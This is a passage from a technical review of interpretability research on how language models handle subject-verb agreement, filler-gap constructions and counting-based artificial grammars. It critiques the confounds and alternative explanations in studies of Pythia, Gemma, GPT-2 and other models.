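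The nearest-noun rule fails on every pair with an attractor. The rule that skips nouns after a preposition fails on the relative clauses, because it picks "doctor" in "The guards that liked the doctor".

Only the sentences with leading phrases provide evidence against the first-noun rule. All 80 Wikipedia sentences begin with "The" and the subject, so they add natural vocabulary but don't test the subject in a new position. With a phrase like "At the office" in front, both sentences of a pair have the same first noun, so the first-noun rule would give the same verb twice. But Pythia-1B's gap was +4.33 for one sentence and −4.31 for the other, which a strict first-noun rule can't explain. A majority rule also fits poorly, because it would choose a singular verb after "At the office, the guards near the doctor".

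However, a rule that picks the first noun that doesn't follow a preposition also fits all the sentences in the table. This rule and the structural rule would predict different verb forms inside a relative clause, as after "The guard that the doctors", but none of the sentences in this study stops at that point.

The six nouns used in the leading phrases, such as "office", "park" and "street", are all singular. This also matters more than it would in a purely behavioural test, because the plural detectors hardly respond to singular nouns. L13H7 could therefore attend to "office" as well as "guards" and still pass on the right number. Testing a plural leading noun, as in "At the offices, the guard near the doctor", would show whether the head attends to the leading noun.

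The relative clauses have the same weakness. In these sentences, the right verb is plural exactly when any noun is plural, so they don't test how the circuit handles a plural attractor inside a relative clause. The sentences with prepositional phrases do have plural attractors, so detecting any plural noun would fail there. But a circuit that detected any plural noun outside a prepositional phrase would give the right verb for every template in the table.

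### What makes the head attend to the subject

L13H7 can pass on the number of "guards" only if it gives a large share of its attention to that word or to another word that carries its number. Yao and colleagues don't test why it attends there. The single direction they found is in the information the head copies, not in the queries and keys that determine where it attends.

Their measurements by token don't fill this gap. They exchanged only what L13H7 receives from one token at a time, and found a large effect for the subject (0.380), a smaller one for the preposition (0.184) and almost none for the attractor (0.016). But the attractor is the same word in both sentences of a pair, so its vector can differ only if an earlier layer has added information about the subject to it. The low score therefore shows that the subject's number doesn't travel through the attractor, not that L13H7 is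 unaffected by the attractor's own number.

The circuit's design also assumes the subject's position is known. The circuit includes the ten plural detectors only at the subject's token, and when the subject moves, as in the sentences with leading phrases, the researchers apply their intervention at its new position. They tested what these neurons respond to using 447 pairs of nouns, with each noun directly after "The" at the start of a text, where it would normally be a subject. The neurons may respond just as strongly to "doctors" in "The guard near the doctors", which would mean they detect plural nouns in general rather than plural subjects specifically.

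A further test replaced the activations of other neurons in the same layers and positions with those from randomly chosen sentences. The agreement gap stayed about the same, at 3.68 when the random sentence's subject had the same grammatical number as the original subject and 3.54 when it had the opposite number. These neurons therefore contribute little information about number. But all the random sentences had a prepositional phrase after the subject, so the replacement would have preserved any information that marks the first noun as the subject.

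In Pythia, a word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it, so "guard" has the same vector in "The guard near the doctors" and "The guard that the doctors". But the next verb should agree with "guard" in the first case and with "doctors" in the second. To select the right subject in both, the model has to use information in the vectors of later words, such as a representation of "near" or "that" in the last token's vector.

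A test of selection could compare "The guard near the doctors" with "Near the guard the doctors" and swap only the head's attention shares, so that each noun gets the share it had in the other sentence. If this changed the verb, the head's attention would be part of how the model chooses between the nouns. If the shares were already the same in both sentences, the choice would have to happen elsewhere, perhaps before layer 13 or through another head such as L15H2.

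### The preposition, the adverb and the remaining errors

The two heads that carried number early in training got it almost entirely from the subject's own token. L13H7 also used the preposition, and did so more as training went on. The effect through the preposition was about 13% as large as the effect through the subject at step 18,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 48% at the end of training. The 18-neuron circuit leaves out this second path.

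"Near" is also the same in both sentences of a pair, so earlier layers must have copied the subject's number to it. This copying could be structural, because the preposition begins the phrase that modifies the subject. But copying the number of the noun just before the preposition would work equally well on these sentences. "The guard near the doctors by the car" would distinguish the two explanations. If the number comes from the noun just before the preposition, "by" would get the plural from "doctors", and a head that relied on the last preposition would receive the wrong number.

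The circuit does much worse when an adverb comes between the attractor and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The model itself handles these sentences well, with a gap of +3.70, slightly larger than without the adverb. But swapping the circuit's activations only reduced the gap to +0.56, so the model still preferred the original verb. Some other route must carry much of the number information here.

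Yao and colleagues suggest that the last eight neurons may work only when the model predicts a verb right after a noun phrase. Their results for object relative clauses don't quite fit this, because "The guard that the doctor liked" ends in a verb and the circuit's sufficiency is still 80%. The problem may be specific to adverbs, which also changed the subject's effect in Finlayson and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2. Exchanging head L13H7 alone on the adverb sentences would show whether it still carries grammatical number. If it does, the missing components would come after it.

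Pythia-1B also makes some agreement errors, which became more common during training. Its accuracy fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 (about 2 wrong pairs out of 192) to 94.8% at the end (about 10). The errors at the end occur in sentences where the attractor and subject differ in number. The median accuracy of the Pythia-410M models also fell, from 96.9% to 91.7%.

Over the same period, the average agreement gap in Pythia-1B rose slightly, from 3.21 to 3.48. Averaging over balanced sentences cancels out the attractor's influence, so if that influence grew, it could lower accuracy without lowering the average gap. Greater variation between individual sentences could do the same. Swapping only the attractor would show whether L13H7 also carries the attractor's number or whether that information reaches the verb by a separate route.

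### Features at the boundary of a phrase

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for agreement circuits made of features instead of neurons. They used sparse autoencoders to break down the vectors of Pythia-70M, then estimated how much each feature affects the verb. For a pair of sentences, the simplest estimate is

effect ≈ gradient × (activation on the second sentence − activation on the first)

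They built separate circuits for four of Finlayson and colleagues' structures, including verbs inside a relative clause. Fewer than 100 features (and error terms for what the autoencoders don't explain) accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb. Circuits made of individual vector entries needed about 1,500 entries to account for half of it. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 18 neurons in Pythia-1B, because the models, units and measures differ.

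For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues describe two paths. In one, features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs of any kind. In the other, features that detect the start of a prepositional phrase or relative clause help move the subject's number to the end of the clause.

Of all the components in these circuits, these boundary features come closest to responding to phrase structure. But this method, like patching, finds only components that respond to the difference between the paired sentences, so the boundary features in the circuit must also depend on the subject's number. They resemble the preposition path in Pythia-1B, where a word that begins a phrase carries the number of the noun before it. This method would miss a feature that only marked boundaries, even though such a feature could guide the choice of noun.

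Marks and colleagues also had to simplify the circuit to interpret it. Their simplified version has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, which means it recovers only about a fifth of the model's preference when everything else is averaged out. The complete mechanism may include steps that this version leaves out.

### One number direction for English and Spanish

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) found a similar route in Google's Gemma 2B, using English sentences like "The executive that embarrassed the manager has". The attention head with the largest effect is also head 7 of layer 13, a coincidence, since the two models are unrelated. The head's output varies mainly along one direction, which separates singular from plural subjects. One MLP neuron in the same layer promotes plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when it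 is negative.

The same head and neuron matter in Spanish. The researchers found the number direction from 50 English examples and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, which made the model prefer plural verbs. Subtracting the direction on sentences with plural subjects made it prefer singular verbs. The model's top predictions other than verbs stayed mostly the same.

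This is strong evidence that the two languages share a signal for number. But the researchers added the signal at the last token, after the model had already chosen a noun. Their Spanish pairs also change the article and the verb in the relative clause along with the subject noun, as in "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" and "Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante". Patching between these sentences can't show which of the three words supplied the number.

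The head's attention also leaves it unclear where the model selects the subject. The main head in Gemma 2B attends broadly to the earlier words, while a weaker head in layer 17 focuses on the subject noun. Patching also showed that the words "that" and "embarrassed" receive information about the subject in the middle layers. If the subject's number has already spread to several words by layer 13, the main head may not have to find the subject.

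Gidi and colleagues found a broader version of this overlap across 29 languages. The attention heads that matter are more alike among languages whose verbs change with the subject than between those languages and ones like Chinese, whose verbs don't. English falls in between, and resembles the first group most in the third person singular, the one form where its regular verbs take an ending. This is evidence of shared machinery for verb forms, but the prompts contain only one possible subject, so they don't test whether the way of choosing the subject is also shared.

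### "Alice and Bob" in GPT-2

*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) contrasts "Alice", which takes "walks", with "Alice and Bob", which takes "walk". Most agreement studies leave out this contrast. Both names in "Alice and Bob" are singular, so copying the number of any single noun, such as the nearest or the first, gives the wrong verb, and so does following the majority.

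Africa ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 Small by the effect of patching each one, then added them to a circuit one at a time if they improved its accuracy. When the subject was "Alice", a circuit of 12 of the model's 144 heads reached 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for the full model. When the subject was "Alice and Bob", the circuit had 23 heads but reached only 53% accuracy, compared with 88% for the full model.

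This circuit doesn't explain plural agreement, because the model can evidently do something here that the circuit can't. Africa suggests that plural information may be spread across many components, including the MLPs. But he warns against reading much into the failure, because the search could have missed heads that help only in combination.

Even the full model could get "Alice and Bob" right by simply choosing a plural verb whenever "and" has appeared. That rule would fail on "The friend of Alice and Bob", which takes "walks". Adding this contrast would make the task a useful test for circuits like the one in Pythia-1B, whose first step responds to plural nouns, because "Alice and Bob" contains none.

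### Different circuits from different words

All these circuits depend on the sentences researchers used to find them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that common and rare words led to different circuits for a copying task, though the circuits did the same job. Its method starts with the whole model and removes each connection that has little effect on the predictions.

The agreement experiment tested five Pythia models on six-token prompts with nouns from different frequency ranges. The researchers extracted 15 circuits from each model. On average, a circuit kept about 90% to 94% of the full model's accuracy. When they removed the circuit's connections instead, accuracy was less than 1%.

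For the three ranges with nouns of matched length, circuits from different ranges shared about as many connections as circuits from repeated runs on the same range. Each circuit's connections outside the shared core helped other ranges 94% to 99% as much as they helped the circuit's own range. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five circuits from a run alone recovered almost all of a circuit's accuracy.

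The researchers also checked that their method could detect mechanisms that differ. They trained small models to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on the first token. Circuits for one task were almost no help on the other.

The exact list of components in a circuit found on a single template isn't unique. Another run, or other nouns, might have given a somewhat different list for the same computation.

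However, the experiment does not show whether the circuit selects the subject. Its attractors always had the opposite number from the subject, so a rule that chose the opposite of the nearest noun's number would always have been right. The method also keeps or removes each connection at all tokens together, so a circuit that takes number from the subject could contain the same connections as one that takes it from the attractor.

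### When a circuit fails on a variant of its task

Changing the form of the task has a larger effect than changing its words. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made several versions of four tasks, such as completing sums and recalling which object is in which box, that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others, in three models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B.

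Of 136 pairs of versions, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. Some of the largest drops in faithfulness came with a change of position. In Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task, but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

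None of the tasks tested agreement, but this result is directly relevant to circuits traced on sentences where the subject always comes first, because those circuits may retrieve the first item whether or not it is the subject.

Using a mixture of sentences to find the circuit doesn't solve the problem. When Rai and colleagues combined arithmetic with the box task, they got one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The model evidently uses different mechanisms for the two tasks, since the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Most connections in the combined circuit were also in at least one of the separate circuits. A circuit that works well on a mixture of agreement sentences could likewise contain a shortcut for some of them and a better rule for the rest.

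Yao and colleagues tested whether their circuit carries over to other sentences, and it mostly does. They also put activations from sentences with relative clauses into sentences with prepositional phrases, which gave a sufficiency of 95% to 97%. But they searched for a circuit only on sentences with prepositional phrases. Because circuits often carry over in only one direction, one found on sentences with relative clauses might include components that theirs lacks.

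A more demanding test would be to find one circuit on sentences like "The guard near the doctors" and another on sentences like "Near the guard the doctors", then try each circuit on the other kind of sentence. If the Pythia-1B circuit just carries the number of the first noun, it should fail on the second kind, provided that the researchers don't supply the subject's position.

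## Whether constructions and artificial grammars share components

The head noun is the first noun in "The keys to the cabinet are here" and the second in "The cabinet's keys are here". A model that follows the structural rule can use the same components for both sentences, because the verb has the same relation to its subject in each. A model that relies on word order needs a different shortcut for each and is more likely to use different components. Researchers can locate the components that matter for each kind of sentence and measure how much they overlap. If a model uses many of the same components for sentences that share a structural relation but differ in word order, that favors an abstract rule.

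Overlap can have other causes, though. In both sentences the verb has to agree with "keys", so components that carry a plural or promote "are" would be on both lists even if the model found "keys" in two different ways. If researchers compare grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, the lists may share components that respond to anything odd. A shared component can also do something different in each construction. The comparison of GPT-2 neurons across agreement sentences gave mixed results, and the Pythia-1B circuit, which works on several kinds of sentence, may only carry number.

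### Units that respond to grammatical errors

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared 67 phenomena of English grammar in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 minimal pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each phenomenon. A "unit" here is one entry of a layer's output vector. For each phenomenon, they selected units in three steps:

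1. Run the model on every sentence and record the size of each unit's activation at the last token, ignoring its sign.
2. For each unit, compare the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with a t-statistic.
3. Keep the 1% of units with the highest values.

The t-statistic is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

where m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activation sizes on the two kinds of sentence, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n is the number of sentences of each kind.

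Two random sets of this size would share about 1% of their units. When the researchers split the pairs for one phenomenon in half and selected units from each half, the two sets shared 63% to 95% of their units, so the selection is fairly stable. The table shows the average percentage overlap for the three types of agreement in BLiMP.

| Type of agreement | Within the type | With the other two types | With the rest of grammar |
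|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 68.9 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Subject and verb | 40.3 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("the boys… themselves") | 23.1 | 15.3 | 5.7 |

The three types of agreement share far more units with one another than with the rest of grammar, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category inside these models. They found no unit in any model that was on the list for all 67 phenomena. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was on the list for 52.

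The three types may have number in common rather than structure. A determiner such as "these" usually comes right before its noun, or with an adjective in between, so a rule about neighboring words handles it well. The units that determiner-noun agreement shares with subject-verb agreement are therefore unlikely to be the ones that find the subject. The activations also come from the end of the sentence, after the model has read the wrong verb, so the selected units may respond to a mismatch between singular and plural, whichever rule led the model to expect the other form.

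A control experiment suggests that some of the overlap isn't specific to grammar. The researchers replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning of the sentences but kept them grammatical. The overlap between units selected for this contrast and the agreement units was 13.3%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues point out that this is lower than the overlap between types of agreement. But it is higher than the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar, and close to the 15.3% in the last row of the table. Some shared units may respond when a noun or verb changes.

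The researchers also set each phenomenon's units to zero and tested the model on pairs they hadn't used to select those units. Accuracy on the same phenomenon fell by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 when they zeroed random units. The average drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. This shows that many of the units matter for their own phenomenon. To show that the shared units matter, researchers would have to remove only the units that subject-verb agreement shares with, for example, determiners, and then test both phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues call their analyses primarily correlational and say that further interventions on the shared agreement units are needed.

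They repeated the comparison in Gemma with Russian and Chinese benchmarks. Russian agreement units overlapped with English agreement units by 10.0% on average, about twice their overlap with units for other English phenomena. For Chinese, the average overlap was 2.2%. Only one of the three Chinese types exceeded chance, at 4.0%: the match between nouns and classifiers, the words that Chinese puts between a numeral and a noun.

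A comparison of 57 languages found more overlap in the units for subject-verb number between languages with similar syntax (a rank correlation of 0.46). In a set of 90 languages, Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 71.8% of their units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Closely related languages also have similar words and endings, which could produce the same pattern. If the units served one abstract agreement rule, languages that arrange their sentences differently should share more of them.

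### Fillers and gaps

In "What did she read?", "what" is the object of "read" even though it comes first. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "read" the gap. Relative clauses and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked" also have fillers and gaps. The filler can be many words away from the verb, so these constructions are another place to look for a structural rule.

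Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested seven such constructions in Pythia models. They used pairs like "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". The first can end there, while the second needs an object such as "him". Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a single direction **a** in a layer's vectors. It then moves the part of the vector along that direction from one sentence to the other:

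b_new = b + (s·a − b·a) a

where b is the vector from the sentence under test and s is the vector from its partner. If the swap makes the model treat "I know that the man liked" as complete, the direction carries information about the filler.

A direction trained on six of the constructions worked on the seventh, significantly better than on two controls, one of which was subject-verb agreement. But directions did not seem to transfer between single-clause sentences and sentences with an extra clause boundary between filler and gap, which, taken at face value, is evidence against a fully general rule.

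Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, give a reason to doubt DAS results of this kind. DAS trained on one set of sentences generalized poorly to another set with different words and templates. Activation patching, which involves no training, gave the same pattern on both sets. The failure to transfer across clauses may therefore reflect how the directions were trained more than how the model works.

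Kumon and Yanaka patched individual attention heads and MLPs for the same seven constructions. In Pythia-1B, the information about the filler followed one route in all of them:

1. In the early layers, MLPs at the filler encode its role.
2. In the middle layers, a few attention heads, mainly heads 5 and 6 of layer 7 and head 2 of layer 9, bring this information to the verb.
3. In later layers, MLPs at the verb turn it into a prediction.

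Sentences about capital cities, in which the two related words were a similar distance apart, showed a different pattern. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a shared mechanism for fillers and gaps. The model learned this mechanism earlier in training for embedded questions than for sentences like "Who the dancer is listening to is…", which are about 15 times rarer, but it ended up using the same mechanism for both.

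Kumon and Yanaka found no similar shared mechanism for negative polarity items, words like "any" and "ever" that need a negative or another suitable word in the sentence. "No", "if" and "only" can all license "any", but the important components and layers varied among the eight constructions tested. They suggest that these words depend on meaning as well as structure, in ways that differ between constructions. This makes the filler-gap result more convincing, because it shows that the method doesn't find a shared mechanism everywhere.

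Still, the seven constructions share a word order as well as a structure. The researchers gave them all the same layout, with the filler first, then "the", a noun and a verb, so that they could compare them token by token. A linear rule such as "after a filler, the next verb has no object" would work for all seven, and a model that followed this rule could also use the same heads throughout.

Kumon and Yanaka also went beyond this layout by multiplying the output of the three heads by up to 1.5 and testing the model on BLiMP. Accuracy rose or stayed the same on nearly all the filler-gap phenomena, including those where the gap is a subject or far from the filler. It also rose on some phenomena without fillers. For subject-verb agreement, all the improvement came from sentences with an attractor. The same change improved results on a benchmark that exposes shortcuts in judging whether one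 sentence follows from another.

The filler-gap heads are in layers 7 and 9, well before head 7 of layer 13, which carries the subject's number in the same model. Yao and colleagues found the later head by changing the subject's number, a method that misses components responding only to structure. The filler-gap heads are therefore reasonable candidates for part of the selection step. But the improvement on attractor sentences doesn't show that these heads pick the subject, since they might only weaken the influence of nearby words. Patching them between "The guard near the doctors" and "Near the guard the doctors" would be more informative.

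### Natural grammars and position-based grammars

Another approach is to look for components that handle structural rules in general and check whether linear rules use the same ones. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) adapted a 2003 brain-imaging experiment in which people learned real rules of foreign languages and invented rules based on word position. They wrote 18 small grammars, with three natural and three position-based ones for each of English, Italian and Japanese. The table shows the English ones.

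| Grammar | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural: simple statement | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a |
| Natural: subordinate clause | Sheela thinks that the woman reads the chapter | … reads chapter the |
| Natural: passive | a chapter is read by a woman | … by woman a |
| Position: "doesn't" as fifth word | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't |
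| Position: reversed word order | chapter a reads woman a | chapter a reads a woman |
| Position: question word near the end | did a woman reads a when chapter? | did a woman reads a chapter when? |

The six models were Mistral 7B, two sizes of Qwen 2, Llama 2 7B, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt explained the task and gave ten labeled examples from one grammar, five marked "Yes" and five "No". The model then labeled a new sentence. For English and Italian, the models were significantly more accurate on the natural grammars, and the gap was wider in larger models.

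To find the components behind these answers, the researchers used attribution patching, the gradient-based method that Marks and colleagues applied to features. They used it to estimate how much each entry in the output of an attention or MLP block affects the preference between "Yes" and "No". They paired each test sentence with one that had the opposite answer, such as "a woman reads a chapter" with "a woman reads chapter a". They then kept the top 1% of entries for each grammar. In all three languages, pairs of natural grammars shared significantly more of these entries than pairs of one natural and one position-based grammar.

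They then combined the lists into a natural set and a position set. The combined position list was about twice as long, so they cut it to match the natural list's size in each layer. Replacing the natural set's activations with their averages lowered accuracy on natural grammars more than doing the same to the position set. The reverse held for position-based grammars, and random sets had less effect. This selective pattern appeared in both Llama 3.1 models, Mistral and the larger Qwen model, but not in Llama 2 or the smaller Qwen model. It held for English and Italian but only sometimes for Japanese.

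Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that models process the two kinds of grammar with largely separate components. Their experiment shows that different components affect the answers, but it is much less clear that the difference between them has to do with structure.

The sentences that break the natural rules all swap the last two words, so every English one ends in an article, as in "reads chapter a". A model can reject such a sentence because "a" should come before "chapter", without working out the subject, the clause or the passive. The high overlap among natural grammars may therefore only show that the model detects the same local error in the same way.

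The position-based grammars have a similar weakness, since solving them doesn't require counting words. For "doesn't", checking whether it comes last is enough. Correct reversed sentences end in an article, while incorrect ones end in a noun. In all six English grammars, the last word is enough to tell whether a sentence is correct.

The models may use different sets of components for the natural and position-based grammars because ordinary knowledge of English helps only with the natural ones. In the natural grammars, "Yes" goes with normal English and "No" with odd English. In the position-based grammars, both sentences are odd, and the model has to work out from the examples which oddity counts as correct. This explanation is more plausible than a single last-word check for all the grammars, which would probably make the two lists of components overlap more.

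The position-based grammars also shared significantly fewer components with one another than the natural ones did, except in cases like reversal, where the rule is the same across languages. So the results don't point to a single mechanism for linear rules that could be compared with one for structural rules.

To address the problem of familiarity, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues repeated the English experiments with invented words, as in "a wug ungos the snorfle". The components for natural grammars with invented words overlapped strongly with those for ordinary English, and removing the English natural set selectively lowered accuracy on the invented-word versions of the natural grammars. Neither result would be expected if the natural set responded only to familiar sentences. The difference in accuracy between natural and position-based grammars was smaller than with ordinary English,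 and scores were closer to chance.

These results make it unlikely that the components depend mainly on word meanings or on memorized pairs like "a chapter". They don't rule out a local check of word order, because the incorrect sentences still swap the last two words and the articles are still real. "A wug ungos snorfle the" is wrong in English because it ends in "the", so the position of the article is enough to explain the results.

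The researchers list other limitations. Each component may respond to many features, and a list of components doesn't show how many mechanisms are involved or what they compute. Asking for a judgment of grammaticality may itself make the model attend to valid English, whatever rule the examples follow. Judging unnatural sentences is also a rare task, so it could be harder for a model even if it used the same mechanism for both kinds of grammar.

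A better comparison could follow one of the Italian grammars, which makes the first article agree in gender with the last noun. It accepts "un donna legge un capitolo" ("a woman reads a chapter"), with a masculine article before a feminine noun, and rejects the correct "una donna legge un capitolo". An English version could use "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". A structural grammar would accept the first sentence, and a nearest-noun grammar would accept the second. Both grammars would use the same sentences with opposite labels, so neither the last word nor the oddness of the sentences could explain a difference between the two sets of components. The structural labels would still match normal English, so invented words would remain useful as an additional control.

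### Training on rules that count words

Instead of giving a trained model ten examples, researchers can train a model on a whole language with a linear rule. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, did this to test Noam Chomsky's claim that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. Three of their languages replace the ending of present-tense verbs with a separate marker, s for singular and p for plural:

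- **NoHop:** the marker comes right after the verb, as in "He clean s his very messy bookshelf".
- **TokenHop:** the marker comes four tokens after the verb.
- **WordHop:** the marker comes four words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf s".

Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on about 100 million words of each language. The models learned all three rules but predicted the marker best in NoHop and worst in WordHop. The researchers concluded that the models are biased against rules that involve counting.

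They also swapped internal vectors between sentences with singular and plural subjects. In all three languages, number information was at the subject's token until about layer 3 and then moved to the last token before the marker. The route is the same even though the languages have different rules for placing the marker, so this shared mechanism clearly doesn't show which rule a language has. The route carries the number, and the placement rule only determines where the model has to use it.

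Hunter objects that the comparison doesn't pit counting against structure. The noun that controls the marker is the same in NoHop and WordHop, and so is the structural rule that identifies it. WordHop merely adds a displacement that NoHop lacks. A fair rival would move the marker by a structural rule, for example to the end of the verb's object:

| Four words after the verb | After the object |
|---|---|
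| He clean the bookshelf with glee s | He clean the bookshelf s with glee |
| He clean it with a big s red broom | He clean it s with a big red broom |

Both rules separate the marker from the verb, so a difference in learning would be more informative about counting. Hunter acknowledges that such sentences are hard to produce in bulk, because linguists don't always agree on which phrase counts as the verb's object or complement.

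The original result has also not held up consistently. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 from scratch on nine languages and altered versions of each, including one with a marker three tokens after the verb. In most cases, the model learned the altered version about as easily as the original. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) reports that ordinary English was harder for models than Italian or Russian altered with the counting rule.

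Hunter's objection is weaker against results like these. If a counting rule is harder than simple adjacency, the cause could be the distance or the counting, but if it is about equally easy, neither can add much difficulty. However, these studies measure perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts all the tokens in a text. Only a small share of those tokens are markers, so difficulty with the markers might barely affect the measure.

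Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, used a rule that puts "NOT" at the start of a sentence with an even number of words and at the end of one with an odd number. When trained on 10,000 simple sentences, GPT-2 had a final loss almost twice as high with this rule as on plain English. On a corpus of about 100 million words, the two losses were nearly equal. They trained only one model for each condition, so this is weak evidence that more data makes counting easier.

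In November 2026, Jia, Zhang and colleagues extended the test to larger models in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for WordHop than for NoHop.

| Model | Parameters | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 0.1 billion | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 1.9% |
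| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues argue that the gap shrinks because larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammatical form. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Qwen model has a much smaller gap than either Llama model. Differences in pretraining or in how the models split text into tokens may matter more.

The larger models had also already learned English before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them, so they mainly had to learn where the marker goes. Their success shows that a pretrained model can learn a counting rule when the data requires it. The WordHop sentences can't show which rule a model adopts when the data fits both, because they consistently support counting.
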